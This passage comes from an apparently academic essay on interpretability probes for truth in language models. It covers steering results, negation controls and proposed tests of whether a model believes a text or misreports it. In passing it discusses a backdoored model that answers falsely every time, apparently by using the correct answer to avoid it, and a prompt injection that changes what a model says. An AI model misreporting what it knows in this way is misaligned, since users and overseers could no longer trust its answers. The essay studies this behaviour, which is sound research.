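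They also tested whether the model uses these directions. They showed LLaMA-2-13B statements about what Spanish words mean, asked it to label each one true or false, and pushed the activations at the end of the statement along a direction found from statements about cities and their negations. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels a false statement "true" as confidently as a true one, pushing false statements towards truth scored 0.85. Pushing true statements towards falsehood scored 0.97.

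This is good evidence that the model uses something close to truth when labelling statements, but a push along a direction that didn't come from truth also changed its labels. Marks and Tegmark calculated that direction from text that was merely probable or improbable, with no factual claims in it, and it scored 0.70 and 0.54. Their probes can't simply be measuring probability, because among the negated statements about cities, the true ones tend to be less probable. The task asked for a label, so unlike the umbrella example, it didn't test whether the same representation guides other decisions.

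### Newer tests of logic and context

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. They counted a probe as successful if it ranked a true statement above a false one more than half the time, which is a weak test. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes for the earlier failures.

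The Beijing example shows why this doesn't follow from failed transfer alone. The truth was in every activation, but training the probe only on positive statements did not push it to separate truth from association. The result does support the claim that truth becomes easier to find in more capable models.

Bao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on compound statements. Probes trained on simple statements worked on statements joined by "and". They also worked on statements joined by "or", though less well on some topics. Four kinds of probe scored 1.0 on the trained model but between 0.50 and 0.58 (chance is 0.5) on a version with random weights, so the probes were not creating the distinction themselves.

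Tests of negation need a further control, because a probe may respond merely to an extra word. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in tests on 16 models. This worsened the consistency scores of models that had separated statements from their negations well, which suggests that those models were responding to the meaning of "not". The same control would suit "Alice does not live in Laos". But Sadiekh and colleagues used pairs of harmful and harmless statements about social groups, so their result could also come from a representation of what is acceptable to say, which would reverse when "not" turns an insult into its denial.

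A probe needs a label other than "true" or "false" for suppositions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes with more than two classes scored substantially higher than two-class probes. It concludes that the two-class probes partly tracked truth but were confounded by spurious correlations. An extra class could let a probe avoid labeling "Suppose Alice lives in Laos" as true or false, but that alone would not show that the model was supposing anything.

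Bao and colleagues put worked examples, some with wrong answers, before a multiple-choice question. The wrong answers hardly affected the probes' scores for the final answer, which suggests that a probe can score one claim without being affected by every falsehood near it. That is encouraging for "Bob says Alice lives in Laos", but the result may not carry over. The study did not test suppositions or reported speech, and its wrong examples were about other questions, whereas Bob's claim is about Alice herself.

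In another test, probes trained on general facts could also distinguish correct from incorrect answers to questions about a passage, and accurate from inaccurate summaries of news articles. Bao and colleagues present this as successful generalization. It is also a problem for reading out beliefs, because the probe's score seems to rise both when a statement is true and when the passage supports it. The passages were ordinary ones about science, general knowledge and news, so the statements they supported were usually true. Testing the probes on passages that contradict well-known facts would show which of the two the score follows.

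Even a correct belief readout would not always give the right answer, because a model can believe something false. Bao and colleagues used a truth probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions, which raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. Their reported figures imply that the probe kept 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers it kept may be probe errors, and others may be answers the model believed. We can't tell which are which by scoring the probe against the facts.

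### Did the model believe the passage?

Feng and colleagues found that, in adversarial tests, the decoded propositions were closer to the text than the model's answers were. They infer that language models often "encode a faithful world model but decode it unfaithfully". On this view, when the text says that Alice lives in Laos and the model answers otherwise, the model believes the text but something later in its processing changes the answer.

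Alternatively, the middle layers might record what the passage says, while later layers determine what the model acts on. The probes read only the middle layers, at the words of the passage, so they could recover an accurate record of the passage even if the model never accepted it as true.

The adversarial tests don't all support the same explanation. The prompt injection changed only what the model was told to say, which fits Feng and colleagues' interpretation. In the backdoor test, the most informative result is the model's score of zero. A model that had lost track of the passage and guessed among the 16 countries would be right about one time in 16. To be wrong every time, the backdoored model probably has to use the correct answer in order to avoid it, which also fits their interpretation fairly well. However, if the model also gave the wrong names, that alone would reduce the score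 to zero.

The gender-bias test fits the alternative better, because misreporting would not explain why the model became truthful whenever the text agreed with the stereotype. The model seems more likely to have combined the passage with an existing association, which often outweighed the passage. In that case, "the CEO is male" may be closer to what the model believes than the passage's correct binding, even if a probe can recover that binding from the middle layers.

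Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the model a task that depends on where Alice lives without asking about it. Suppose a Spanish passage says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, and the backdoored model answers that Alice lives in Peru. In a separate run, researchers would ask it to address a parcel to her. The runs have to be separate because a model may follow what it has already written. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, when a reasoning step included the counts, the models' answers followed the written count even when it was wrong.

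If the model addresses the parcel to Laos, it is acting on the passage while giving a false answer, as Feng and colleagues' interpretation predicts. If it writes "Peru", it may have concluded that Alice is in Peru, or it may be repeating its false answer in a new task. The researchers should then swap the binding tags in the middle layers, so that the record of the passage pairs Alice with Peru, and ask for the address again.

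| Address before the swap | Address after the swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Laos | Peru | The model acts on the passage and misreports it when asked |
| Peru | Peru | Later layers settled on Peru for reasons unrelated to the passage |
| Peru | Anywhere except Peru | The model uses the passage to produce a consistent falsehood |

The last result would be the hardest to interpret, because the model would be using the correct binding, but never as someone would who believed it and wanted the parcel to arrive. Herrmann and Levinstein anticipate this difficulty, noting that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so one can't identify a model's beliefs from its behaviour without some idea of what it is trying to do.

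Researchers could also train a probe on later layers to read what the model will act on. The training texts would have to include cases in which the model departs from the passage. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a truth probe fit only on cases where the model complies can't tell the truth from the prescribed answer. Feng and colleagues' template texts have the same limitation. The model answered every question about them correctly, so the labels for what the passage says and for what the model will act on would be identical.
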